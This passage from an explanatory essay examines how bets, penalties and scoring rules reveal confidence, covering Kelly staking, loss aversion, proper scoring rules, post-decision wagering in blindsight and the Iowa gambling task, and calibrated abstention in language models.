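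p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = (1 + L)p − L

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and no answer scores zero. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score from answering is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L) and zero when the two are equal. It therefore makes sense to answer only if confidence is at least L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 80% for a penalty of 4 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Older versions of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. That put the threshold at 20%, the chance of guessing correctly at random.

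Kalai and colleagues propose using the rule in reverse. The tester picks a threshold t, sets the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), and states both in the instructions. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 (their paper mistakenly gives 2). They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and says "I don't know" otherwise. A tester can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

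The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. A bet that wins 1 or loses 4 requires the same confidence as one that wins 0.2 or loses 0.8. He, He and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* to train models to follow such thresholds. As the threshold approaches 100%, the penalty grows without limit and can destabilize training. They therefore shrink all the payoffs by the same factor, which leaves the best choice unchanged.

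One choice shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below a threshold, but several choices with different penalties can narrow the range. A model that answers a question when the penalty is 4 but declines it when the penalty is 9 has acted as if its confidence were between 80% and 90%.

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the rule should also keep its accuracy on the questions it answers at or above the threshold, because each of those answers has at least that chance of being right. He and colleagues stress that this describes an ideal. A small model they trained was right on only about 81% of the questions it answered when prompted for 90%.

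### Choosing the size of a stake

Some experiments ask for a stake instead. The participant picks one of two answers and then stakes a high or a low amount at even money, winning the stake if the answer is right and losing it if the answer is wrong. If the participant's confidence in the answer is p, a stake of S has an expected profit of pS − (1 − p)S, or (2p − 1)S, which increases with S whenever p is above 50%. With only two options, even a slight preference for one answer puts p above 50%. A participant who wants as much money as possible should therefore stake high on almost every trial, so a high stake doesn't show whether they are 51% or 99% sure.

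Different payoffs would make the choice more informative. In general, a person should raise the stake when:

p > extra loss / (extra loss + extra gain)

At even money, the extra loss equals the extra gain, so the threshold is 50%. If the low stake wins or loses £1 and the high stake wins £4 or loses £10, choosing the high stake adds £3 to the possible gain and £9 to the possible loss, so the threshold is 75%.

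Letting the bettor choose any amount may reveal the degree of confidence more precisely. Suppose a market sells a contract that costs m and pays 1 if the answer is right. A bettor with capital of 1 spends a fraction f of it and gets f/m contracts. That leaves the bettor with 1 − f + f/m if the answer is right and 1 − f if it is wrong.

How much a bettor should spend depends on their utility, the value they put on money. With linear utility, where every pound is worth the same, the bettor maximizes expected capital, which is 1 + f(p/m − 1). If their probability p is above the price m, this keeps rising with the fraction f they spend, so they should spend everything. At a price of 0.6, someone who is 61% sure would stake as much as someone who is certain.

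With logarithmic utility, each doubling of capital is worth the same, and losing everything is infinitely bad. The bettor then maximizes:

p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives:

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

The Kelly criterion, a rule gamblers use to size bets, sets the stake at (p − m)/(1 − m) of the bettor's capital, where p is the bettor's confidence in an answer and m is the probability implied by the odds. With p = 0.8 and m = 0.6, the stake is 0.2/0.4, or half the capital. A right answer then increases the capital by a third, and a wrong one halves it.

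An observer who knows that the bettor has logarithmic utility can calculate p from the stake as m + f(1 − m). But a more cautious bettor who is also 80% sure might stake only a quarter of their capital. An observer who still assumed logarithmic utility would calculate 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 and wrongly conclude that the bettor was 70% sure.

### How loss aversion breaks the inference

Many people dislike losing £10 more than they like winning £10. If a loss weighs λ times as much as an equal gain, raising an even-money stake is worthwhile only when the probability of winning, p, exceeds λ/(1 + λ). For λ = 2.74, an estimate from research on people, the threshold is 2.74/3.74, or about 73%. Someone with this λ who is 70% sure on every trial will stake low every time, just as a pure guesser might.

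The effect is larger when the penalty is heavy. With a penalty of 4, the same person gives a wrong answer 10.96 times the weight of a right one, which moves the threshold from 80% to about 92%. They can sincerely say they are 90% sure and decline to answer without being inconsistent.

An experimenter who knew a person's loss aversion, λ, could compensate for it by paying 2.74 times the stake for a right answer. In practice λ varies from person to person, and the experimenter sees only the stakes, which depend on both confidence and attitude to loss.

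### When wagers measure awareness

Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi (2015), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness*, worked out what must be true of a person for high and low stakes to measure their awareness correctly. They analysed post-decision wagering, which Persaud, McLeod and Cowey introduced in 2007 as a direct measure of awareness. A participant decides whether a signal, such as a faint light, was present, and then stakes a high or a low amount on that decision. In their model, awareness is a number from 0 (sure that there was no signal) to 1 (sure that there was one), and ½ means the participant has no idea. Experimenters want a low stake to indicate ½ and a high stake to indicate any other value.

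The theorem is that wagering measures awareness in this way if and only if the participant is rational, risk-neutral and unbiased. A rational participant chooses whatever has the highest expected value for them, a risk-neutral one weighs gains and losses equally, and an unbiased one doesn't use earlier trials to guess what comes next.

If any of these conditions fails, a stake has more than one explanation. A participant who isn't maximizing anything may stake low for reasons unrelated to awareness. A loss-averse participant may stake low despite being fairly sure, and one who gives gains more weight than losses may stake high on a guess. After a run of lights, a biased participant may expect another and stake high without having seen it. The experimenter can reduce this bias by choosing the signals at random, but has no similar control over attitudes to risk.

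Even an ideal participant's bets may not reveal their awareness, because someone with no idea has an expected profit of zero from either stake. Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris therefore objected that always staking high is a best strategy, whatever the participant's awareness. Ferraioli and colleagues correctly reply that staking low when unaware does equally well, but the experimenter then has to hope that unaware participants choose the low stake.

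They avoided ties by designing a wager in which honesty is the only best choice. The participant's reported confidence sets both the prize and the loss. A report of 50% wins 0.25 or loses 0.125, one of 80% wins 0.448 or loses 0.512, and one of 100% wins 0.5 or loses 1. The wager works for a risk-neutral person, and the experimenter can adjust the prizes for anyone whose attitude to risk is known. They also proved that no single scheme of this kind works for every attitude to risk. Their proof assumes that payoffs depend only on the report and the signal, so it doesn't rule out methods that pay by lottery.

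### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Their wager is a proper scoring rule, as is the Brier score. Such rules need careful design because some that look reasonable reward people for overstating their confidence. Suppose a person who reports a probability r of being right earns r points for a right answer and 1 − r for a wrong one. If they believe their probability of being right is p, their expected score is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). When p is above 50%, this rises with r, so the best report is 100% even for someone who is 60% sure. The even-money stake had the same problem.

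The Brier score avoids it by squaring the error. Someone whose real confidence is p and who reports r can expect a penalty of:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report r does not affect p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is zero only when r equals p, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty. Someone who is 80% sure has an expected penalty of 0.16 if they report 80%, 0.17 if they report 90%, and 0.20 if they report 100%.

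Choosing what confidence to report under a scoring rule of this kind amounts to choosing among bets. Moving from 80% to 90% reduces the Brier penalty by 0.03 if the answer is right and increases it by 0.17 if it is wrong. By the rule for raising a stake, the move lowers the expected penalty only for someone who is more than 0.17/(0.17 + 0.03), or 85%, sure. That is the midpoint between the two reports, so each person does best by reporting the figure closest to their real confidence.

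This calculation assumes that people care only about their average score. If the experimenter turns the scores into money, a cautious person may reduce their risk by reporting a number closer to 50% than their real confidence. At exactly 50%, the penalty is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Comparing an answer with a wheel of known odds

In another method, the person chooses between winning £10 if their answer is right and winning £10 if a wheel with a 70% chance of paying out does so. This is a no-loss gamble, because they lose nothing either way. Someone who wants the £10 should choose the option they think is more likely to pay, so choosing the answer indicates that they are more than 70% confident in it.

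The attitude to risk cancels out. The difference in expected utility between betting on the answer and betting on the wheel is:

(p − 0.7) × [U(£10) − U(nothing)]

The part in square brackets is positive for anyone who wants the money, however cautious or reckless they are, and its size doesn't affect the choice. Loss aversion has no effect because neither option can lose them money.

The experimenter can repeat the choice with different wheels or get an exact figure in one step. In that version, the person names a number r, and a computer then draws the wheel's odds at random between 0 and 100%. If the odds are at least r, the wheel decides the prize, and otherwise the answer does. Economists call this the stochastic Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. The overall chance of winning is:

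rp + (1 − r²)/2

The chance of winning is highest when the stated confidence, r, equals the person's actual confidence, p. Someone who is 80% sure wins 82% of the time by naming 80%, and 80% of the time by naming either 60% or 100%. Naming 60% means sometimes accepting a wheel with odds of, for example, 65%, when their own answer was the better bet. Naming 100% means turning down wheels with odds above 80%, which were better bets than their answer.

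*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) combines a lottery with a scoring rule. The person wins a fixed prize if the penalty for their report is smaller than a randomly drawn number, so a better expected score raises their chance of winning the prize rather than its size. According to the abstract of the published version, *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, the method can work even for people who don't maximize expected utility.

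These methods still assume that people have no preference between betting on a wheel and betting on their own answer when both seem equally likely to win. Some people dislike betting when they don't know the odds, and might choose a 70% wheel over an answer they are 72% sure of. Others may enjoy betting on their own judgement. Either preference would shift the measured confidence.

### Why people still misreport

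Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule on a question with an obvious answer. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and then asked for the chance that it had selected the red urn. An honest participant only had to repeat the number. They offered an $8 prize and told the students in the instructions that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning it.

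One group could also see exactly how each report would affect their chances. In that group, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that saw no such figures. Only 15% of the informed participants gave the correct number in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the uninformed ones. The informed group's false reports tended towards 50%. Economists had blamed risk aversion for a similar tendency under older scoring rules, but in this experiment the participants' separately measured attitudes to risk didn't predict it.

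The payoffs suggest a different reason. These are the chances of winning when the red urn really has an 80% chance:

| Report | If the urn is red | If the urn is blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A participant who reports 70% instead of 80% lowers their overall chance of winning the prize by one percentage point but raises it by 15 points in the unlucky case. One participant explained that sticking to 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

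Several variations of the experiment suggest that the payoffs caused the false reports. A calculator that showed the overall chance of winning cut false reports to 32.5% and removed the pull towards 50%. In a group that learned about the payoffs only from feedback after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. When Danz and colleagues dropped the question about belief and asked people to choose a pair of winning chances, most still failed to choose the best pair.

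Such distortions can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why men more often chose to compete in a tournament. They found the same pattern when participants didn't see the payoff figures, but the gender gap in confidence disappeared when they did.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyses the original data, without new participants, and confirms the bias towards 50%. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several of these methods online with just asking people what they believed. According to the summary in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the theoretically sound methods didn't always produce better data. A proof that honest reporting is the best strategy is therefore not evidence that people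 will report honestly, especially when a false report costs them so little.

### Acting on a mistaken report

Suppose the invented model from earlier always acts on its stated confidence. It now faces a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer on its 100 questions, so it should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. It answers the 60 questions it rates at 90% and declines the 40 it rates at 60%.

If the model's stated confidence were accurate, it would get 54 of the 60 questions right and 6 wrong, for a score of 54 − 24 = +30. It actually gets 45 right and 15 wrong, for a score of 45 − 60 = −15, so it would have done better to decline every question. Each choice was the best one given the model's stated confidence, which shows that a model can act consistently with its stated confidence even when that confidence is inaccurate.

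With a milder penalty, the bet would not have revealed the error. At a penalty of 2, the threshold is 67%, and the model would make the same choices and score 45 − 30 = +15. On these 60 questions, its overconfidence leads to a wrong decision only when the threshold is between its actual success rate of 75% and its stated confidence of 90%, which corresponds to a penalty between 3 and 9. On the other 40, where it states 60% but is right half the time, overconfidence leads to a wrong decision only when the penalty is between 1 and 1.5.

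The temperature correction described earlier lowers the 90% figure to 75%. With a penalty of 4, a model acting on the corrected figure would decline everything and score zero. A model that still said 90% but declined everything would also score zero. Its choices would contradict its stated confidence, but it would finish 15 points ahead of a model that said 90% and acted on it.

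## What people know without knowing that they know it

Most native English speakers would say "a big red car" and never "a red big car", but few could state the rule. Psychologists call such knowledge implicit because it guides what people do without their knowing they have it. English speakers can at least tell that "a red big car" sounds wrong. In some experiments, though, people believe they are guessing even though they are right far more often than chance would predict, which is an extreme form of underconfidence.

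*Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) traces experiments on this kind of knowledge back to the late 19th century. The American philosopher Charles Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow tested themselves with a light pressure on a finger followed by a slightly stronger or weaker one. They rated from 0 to 3 how clearly they could tell which was stronger. Even when they gave a 0 and had to pick one anyway, they were right well over half the time. Another psychologist, Boris Sidis, showed people cards from so far away that they reported seeing only a faint blur, but they still did better than chance at telling digits from letters.

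### Two criteria for implicit knowledge

The guessing criterion turns Peirce and Jastrow's result into a rule. If a person does better than chance on the trials they call guesses, they know something without being aware of it. Suppose someone answers 100 two-option questions, calls every answer a guess and gets 60 right. Coin flips would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so the person probably knows something.

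People use the word "guess" loosely. This person may have had no idea on 50 of the questions and a faint hunch on the other 50. If they got 25 right in the first group and 35 in the second, the total is still 60, but all the correct answers above chance come from questions on which they knew they had a hunch. In *Gambling on the unconscious*, Dienes and Seth (2009) tried to prevent this by telling participants that guessing meant their answer was as good as flipping a coin. Participants may not stick to that definition, which is one reason to offer them a no-loss gamble in which they bet on either their answer or a real chance device.

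The zero-correlation criterion uses all the answers. It counts knowledge as unconscious if a person's confidence is unrelated to whether they are right. For example, someone may get 35 of 50 answers right when they are sure, and also 35 of 50 when they are unsure. They clearly know something, but their confidence doesn't show when they know it, so its AUROC is 0.5.

However, an AUROC of 0.5 does not always indicate poor self-knowledge. The invented model that always stated 65% confidence had the same AUROC, and a person like that would know exactly how reliable they were. If every question is equally hard, there may be no differences in difficulty for confidence to reflect. A small experiment can also miss a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy.

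A person can show both conscious and unconscious knowledge in the same task. If they are right on 80% of the answers they are sure of and 60% of their guesses, the difference suggests they have some awareness of what they know. Their accuracy when guessing suggests they also know things without realizing it.

### Replacing the question with a stake

How experimenters ask about awareness can change the answer. In *Post-decision wagering*, Persaud (2009) recalls a patient with amnesia whom the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described in 1911. Claparède had once pricked her hand with a hidden pin. She didn't remember it, but she pulled her hand away whenever she saw him. After persistent questioning, she explained that a person might have a pin in their hand.

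Bets avoid disputes over what "aware" or "confident" means. Persaud argues that the money also gives people a reason to use a faint hunch that they might not bother to report, or might be embarrassed to. In the 2007 post-decision wagering experiments, the high stake was twice the low one, at even money. Since the high stake pays better on average for anyone with even a slight hunch, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey interpreted low stakes after right answers as a sign that participants didn't know they were right.

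Their first participant, known as GY, lost part of his sight when a car accident damaged the visual areas of his brain. He has blindsight, meaning he can often locate a light or tell which way a bar is moving in the blind part of his visual field, although he says he sees nothing there. In the experiment, he had to say whether a faint striped pattern was present. According to Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, he was right on 70% of trials but staked high after only 48% of his right answers. When he could consciously see the pattern, he staked high. With stakes of 1 and 2, always staking high would have earned him 80 units per 100 trials, while choosing stakes at random would have earned him about 60.

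The 48% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often GY staked high after wrong answers. His stakes would be quite informative about when he was right if he did so after 10% of them, but useless if he did so after 48%. Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is* describes his choice of stakes as almost random. The size of the stakes also matters. Fleming and Dolan (2010) found in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* that people with normal sight stake high after fewer of their right answers when the high stake is larger.

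The second experiment had healthy participants memorize strings of letters such as XMTVR. The experimenters then revealed that the strings followed a complicated set of rules, without saying what the rules were, and asked which new strings followed them too. Participants got 81% right but could rarely explain their answers. Scientific American reports that they staked high after 45% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. For 100 strings, that works out roughly as follows:

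| | High stake | Low stake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 36 | 45 | 81 |
| Wrong | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Share right | 86% | 78% | 81% |

With stakes of £1 and £2, these participants would have earned about £92, compared with £124 if they had always staked high. They were right 78% of the time even when they staked low, which indicates unconscious knowledge if a low stake means a guess. But they did better when they staked high, so Dienes and Seth conclude that the participants' knowledge was partly conscious. The stakes had an AUROC of about 0.57, so they distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

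A high stake wouldn't have shown that a participant was aware of the rules, either. Dienes and Seth distinguish knowing that a string is correct from knowing the structure that makes it correct, and a person can be aware of the first kind of knowledge but not the second. For example, an English speaker can be certain that "a red big car" is wrong without being aware of the rule it breaks.

### The dispute over the Iowa gambling task

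The third experiment was an attempt to settle an argument. In the Iowa gambling task, a player draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how the decks differ. Every card wins some play money, but some cards also carry a loss. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, give the results of the first ten cards in each deck:

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
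|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, reported that healthy players began making good choices before they realized which strategy worked best. The players also began to sweat slightly, as measured by skin conductance, when they were about to make a risky choice, even though they didn't yet know it was risky. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, kept choosing badly even after they knew the right strategy, so they could report their knowledge but it didn't control their choices.

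The experimenters had stopped the game at intervals and asked players to tell them all they knew about it and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, objected that people often leave tentative knowledge out of their answers to such broad questions. They gave 20 students a more detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every 10. The students rated each deck, estimated its average result and named the deck they would choose if they had to stick to one.

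Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if the deck was one of the two that had done best for that player so far, because the $100 decks are ahead at first. At every stage, most students could identify one of their best decks, and they tended to identify one more reliably than they chose one. Nearly all those who chose well also reported knowledge that would justify the choice. Unconscious knowledge therefore isn't needed to explain the choices, though Maia and McClelland acknowledge that it isn't ruled out. The students might have worked out their answers only when asked, while something else guided their choices.

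Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that this study had left out both the patients and the skin measurements. The two sides also differed on what counts as knowing. *Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) reviews later studies in which players could rate the decks sensibly after only 20 cards. The review describes this early awareness as a gut feeling, which is well short of being able to explain why a deck is good.

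Scientific American reports that Persaud, McLeod and Cowey instead had players bet $20 or $40 on each card. Players came to favour the good decks, but they usually drew at least 30 cards from them before they began to bet heavily. In another version, the experimenters asked players after every ten cards what they knew about the game, and the delay disappeared. Persaud concludes that questions can change the awareness experimenters are trying to measure. If so, both earlier teams could have described their own players correctly, since detailed questions may make people aware of more than vague ones do.

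Caution is a simpler possible explanation for the delay. A player only has to think a deck is better than the others to prefer it, but may want to be fairly sure before doubling a bet. Regular questions could also have prompted players to compare the decks carefully, giving them knowledge they would not otherwise have had.

Maia and McClelland checked whether their questionnaire affected play. A second group of 20 students, who answered the original broad questions, drew 58.6 of their 100 cards from the good decks on average, compared with 63.55 in the questionnaire group. The difference was not statistically significant. But both groups had to answer questions, so the comparison can't show how people play when they aren't asked any.

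By these averages, players didn't learn very much, since choosing at random would give 50. Players who answered the broad questions drew 27 cards from deck B, almost as many as from deck D, even though B loses money. Chiu and colleagues argue that people were following how often a deck won and paying little attention to its long-term result. Much of the dispute over how players knew the good strategy may therefore concern a strategy that many of them never followed consistently.

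### Bets from children and monkeys

Bets are more useful with participants who can't describe their confidence in words. Ruffman, Garnham and colleagues (2001), in *Does eye gaze indicate implicit knowledge of false belief?*, used bets with children aged three to five. In a typical false-belief story, a character leaves a toy in one place, and someone moves it while the character is away. When an experimenter asks where the character will look for the toy, many three-year-olds name the new place but look at the old one, which is the right answer.

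The researchers wanted to know whether these children were unaware of what their eyes revealed or merely unsure which answer was right. Each child had ten counters, which they could later exchange for stickers, to divide between the places where the character might go. The children bet very heavily on the place they had named, whereas a child torn between two places might have split the counters six and four. Their bets suggest that they were unaware of the other answer.

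This conclusion depends on how children bet when they are unsure. In theory, even a child who is only 60% sure should put all ten counters on one place, so a child could bet heavily despite a lot of doubt. Ruffman and colleagues therefore tested betting in other conditions and found that even slight uncertainty affected the children's bets. The meaning of the children's looks is less certain. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* (2022) examines whether such looks reflect an understanding of belief or something simpler, such as keeping track of what the character could see.

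Several teams have trained rhesus monkeys to stake tokens on their judgements in tests of perception and memory. The monkeys were right more often when they staked more, but still did well above chance when they staked the least. Dienes and Seth point out that, if the stakes reflect whether the monkeys are aware of knowing, the first result indicates conscious knowledge by the zero-correlation criterion and the second indicates unconscious knowledge by the guessing criterion.

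It is a big assumption that a monkey staking the smallest amount thinks it is guessing, because it may simply be less sure. Human adults who did a similar task with stakes of one, two or three tokens were more accurate when they staked two than when they staked one, so they were staking less than the maximum on answers they had some confidence in. A monkey might also learn from the rewards to stake more on bright pictures and less on faint ones, without ever judging its own answers. Dienes and Seth note that even simple machine learning algorithms can learn to bet profitably without being conscious.

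### The same evidence with different thresholds

Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris also challenged the conclusion that GY's stakes proved a lack of awareness. As Persaud recounts, they reasoned that if this were right, a person who used the same sensory evidence for the answer and the stake could never produce GY's pattern. They then showed that a signal detection model could produce it.

An observer's stakes can look random even when they come from the same evidence as the answers. Suppose a pattern appears on 100 of 200 trials, and the observer answers "yes" when an internal signal is above a threshold. This happens on 70 trials with the pattern and 30 without it, so the observer is right on 140 trials (70 "yes" and 70 "no") and wrong on 60. If the observer stakes high after every "yes" and low after every "no", high stakes follow half of the right answers (70 of 140) and half of the wrong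 ones (30 of 60).

Suppose the observer needs a slightly stronger signal to stake high than to answer "yes". Assuming the usual bell curves, the share of high stakes falls to about 48% after right answers, which matches GY's figure, and 46% after wrong ones. This observer could earn more by also staking high on the clearest "no" answers, since a very weak signal is good evidence that there was no pattern. Another observer might stake high only when the signal is far above or far below the threshold for answering "yes". With the right cut-offs, this observer would also stake high after 48% of right answers, but after fewer than a quarter of wrong ones.

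Persaud replies that the betting method does not depend on answers and stakes using different information. If GY used the same information for both, he used it well when answering but not when betting, and Persaud finds this hard to explain unless GY lacked awareness. The mismatch needs an explanation, but it could also be that GY understood a high stake as a way of reporting that he had seen something, or that he disliked losing.

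Other experiments suggest that GY's threshold depended on the instructions he was given. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* describes one in which he was reluctant to say "yes" when asked whether a stimulus was present, but was no longer reluctant once the experimenters told him to guess if he wasn't sure.

But a strict threshold doesn't explain everything about blindsight. *The nature of blindsight* reports that patients are more sensitive when they choose between two alternatives than when they say whether something is present, even after a correction for the difference between the tasks. GY also performed at chance when he had to give the opposite of the correct response, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left, so he could respond to information that he couldn't use flexibly. He may well have been unaware of the patterns he detected, but his stakes are weaker evidence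 of this than the 2007 paper suggested.

### Confidence in an answer and conscious experience

Seth (2008) argues in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* that a bet on an answer reflects whether people think they are right, not whether they had a visual experience. "Metacognitive" here refers to judgements about one's own thinking or performance. If an experimenter told GY that he was right 70% of the time, he would have good reason to stake high on every trial, although he would still see nothing. Someone else might see a dim shape but stake low because they doubt they identified it correctly.

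According to Persaud, Seth argues that no behaviour can measure consciousness directly. Some philosophers hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it, which would make a bet at least relevant evidence. Others reject that requirement. Someone who only wants to know whether stated confidence is reliable doesn't need to settle the question, because they want to measure a judgement about performance.

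### Other reasons for uninformative bets

The problem with GY's stakes applies to any person, animal or AI system. Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 two-option questions right but always stakes low. It may have no idea that it is usually right, but there are other possibilities, and further tests can help tell them apart:

| Possible explanation | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know how often it is right | Tell it that it is right 70% of the time | It starts to stake high |
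| It gives losses extra weight | Offer the same stakes on a wheel with a 70% chance of winning | It stakes low on the wheel too |
| It doesn't want the reward or doesn't understand the bet | Offer the same stakes on a very easy question | It still stakes low |
| It knows its success rate, but the questions are all equally hard for it | Add much easier and much harder questions | Its stakes start to vary with difficulty |

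The explanations can overlap. For instance, a system that is very averse to losses may keep placing low stakes even after it learns its success rate. Stakes that vary with difficulty, as in the last test, would not be evidence of privileged access, since an outsider can often see which questions are easy.

GY staked high when he could see the pattern, which suggests that he understood the bet and wanted the money. But this doesn't show why he staked low on faint patterns. He may not have known that he had detected them, or he may have wanted stronger evidence before risking more.

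## Whether bets measure confidence better than asking, in people

The 2007 wagering experiments treated a low stake after a right answer as a sign that the participant didn't know the answer was right. Schurger and Sher objected a year later that the low stake may only reflect loss aversion. *Measuring consciousness* (Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010) reports that Schurger and Sher tested more than 100 people and encouraged them to stake high, but only two adopted the best strategy of staking high every time.

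Other researchers have used instructions to try to make people less cautious. In *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, participants were told that they could bet high all the time, and that they should do so even on "only a vague hunch". This may offset some loss aversion, but the bet then depends on what each person counts as a vague hunch, and wagers were supposed to avoid that kind of dependence on words.

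### Raising the stakes

Fleming and Dolan changed the size of the stakes while keeping the task the same. Thirteen people watched four-letter strings flash on a screen, each followed by a pattern that made it harder to read. They judged whether each string was a real word, then bet on their answer. The low stake was always 50p, and the high stake was £1, £2, £5 or £10. Each person placed nearly 3,000 bets over two days, but only one randomly chosen bet from each block of trials counted towards their winnings, so the researchers could afford the larger stakes.

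When more money was at risk, people bet high after fewer of their right answers, whether the words were faint or clearer. Their ability to tell words from non-words didn't change. An experimenter who measured awareness by how often people bet high after right answers would have concluded that raising the stakes made people less aware of the same words.

Fleming and Dolan estimated how heavily each participant weighed losses. The average weight was 2.74, the figure used in the earlier calculations, and individual weights ranged from 1.94 to 4.53. Considering loss weighting alone, the threshold for a high stake would be 66% confidence at the lowest weight and 82% at the highest. Two people who were both 75% sure of an answer could therefore choose different stakes.

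A fixed weight on losses can't explain why people became more cautious as the stakes rose, because it gives the same threshold for £1 as for £10. Fleming and Dolan also assume in their model that the value of extra winnings levels off faster than the pain of extra losses. For example, if a loss counts twice as much as a gain at £1 but three times as much at £10, the threshold rises from 67% to 75%.

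Bets can still be informative when people are more cautious, because a person who rarely stakes high may do so mostly when they are right. Measures of discrimination are meant to detect this. Fleming and Dolan calculated a version of d′ from how often people staked high after right answers and after wrong ones. For the faintest words, it fell from 0.91 when the high stake was £1 to 0.50 when it was £10, although their model had predicted a slight rise. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, that drop is like AUROC falling from about 0.74 to 0.64.

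They couldn't say why it fell. The prospect of a large win or loss may distract people from monitoring their own performance, although it didn't make them worse at judging the words. People's willingness to risk £10 may also vary from moment to moment, which would make their bets less informative even if their confidence were as good as before. The fall was measured in 13 people and appeared only with the faintest words, so its size is uncertain. But many experiments on unconscious perception use stimuli just as faint.

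Penalties can also make people cautious about answering. Fleming and Dolan cite a study by Higham in which people taking a scholastic aptitude test could skip questions. A heavier penalty for wrong answers lowered their scores because they skipped more questions.

Caution may also explain the delay in betting on the Iowa gambling task. Konstantinidis and Shanks (2014), in *Don't bet on it!*, argue against using wagering to measure awareness in decisions of this kind. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue more broadly that poor tests of awareness have led researchers to exaggerate how much unconscious influences affect decisions.

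### Sweets, words and cards

Fleming and Dolan compared bets with other bets, while Dienes and Seth compared bets with verbal reports of confidence. Dienes and Seth tested students at the University of Sussex, using the letter-string task from the 2007 experiments. Half of the new strings followed the hidden rules, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

In their first experiment, 40 students staked one or two sweets on each answer, and 30 others said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. The students who staked sweets started with ten and learned their winnings only at the end. Anyone who finished below zero owed nothing.

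Accuracy rose by 10.5 percentage points from low stakes to high stakes, and by 15.2 points from "guess" to "sure". The difference between the two rises wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that words are better. But the 95% confidence interval limits any advantage of stakes to 2 points.

Students who bet also placed low stakes on 63% of their answers, while those who stated their confidence in words described only 46% of theirs as guesses. Under the guessing criterion, betting would therefore make more of people's knowledge look unconscious.

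There is no sign that stakes of real money are more informative than stakes of sweets. In the 2007 experiment with £1 and £2 stakes, accuracy was only 8 points higher at high stakes than at low stakes, although participants got 81% right overall, which left less room for a rise.

Dienes and Seth also measured attitudes to risk. They asked the last 50 students how much they would pay for one of ten tickets in a lottery with a £10 prize, and how much if the prize were £100. A student who cared only about average winnings would offer £1 and £10, or £11 in total, and a lower total indicates risk aversion. Among the students who staked sweets, those with lower totals placed less informative bets. The correlation between the total and a type 2 d′ like Fleming and Dolan's was 0.52. Among those who reported their confidence in words, it was −0.28, not significantly different from zero.

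The more risk-averse students were right less often when they staked high. If they were only being cautious, they should have been right more often, because they would have staked high only when very sure. Dienes and Seth suggest that a high stake may make such people most anxious. Like the fall that Fleming and Dolan found for faint words, this result suggests that stakes can make bets less informative as well as more cautious.

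The second experiment used a no-loss gamble. After judging each string, 30 students shuffled two cards, one marked "SWEET" and the other "NO SWEET", and picked one without looking at its face. They then chose either to win a sweet if their judgement was right or to win one if their card was marked "SWEET". The experimenters asked them to choose the card if they had no preference.

These are the results from both experiments:

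| | Staking sweets | "Guess" or "sure" | Own answer or card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| Low-confidence choices | 63% | 46% | 28% |
| Rise in accuracy from low to high confidence | 10.5 points | 15.2 points | 17 points |
| Correlation of that rise with willingness to take risks | 0.32 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

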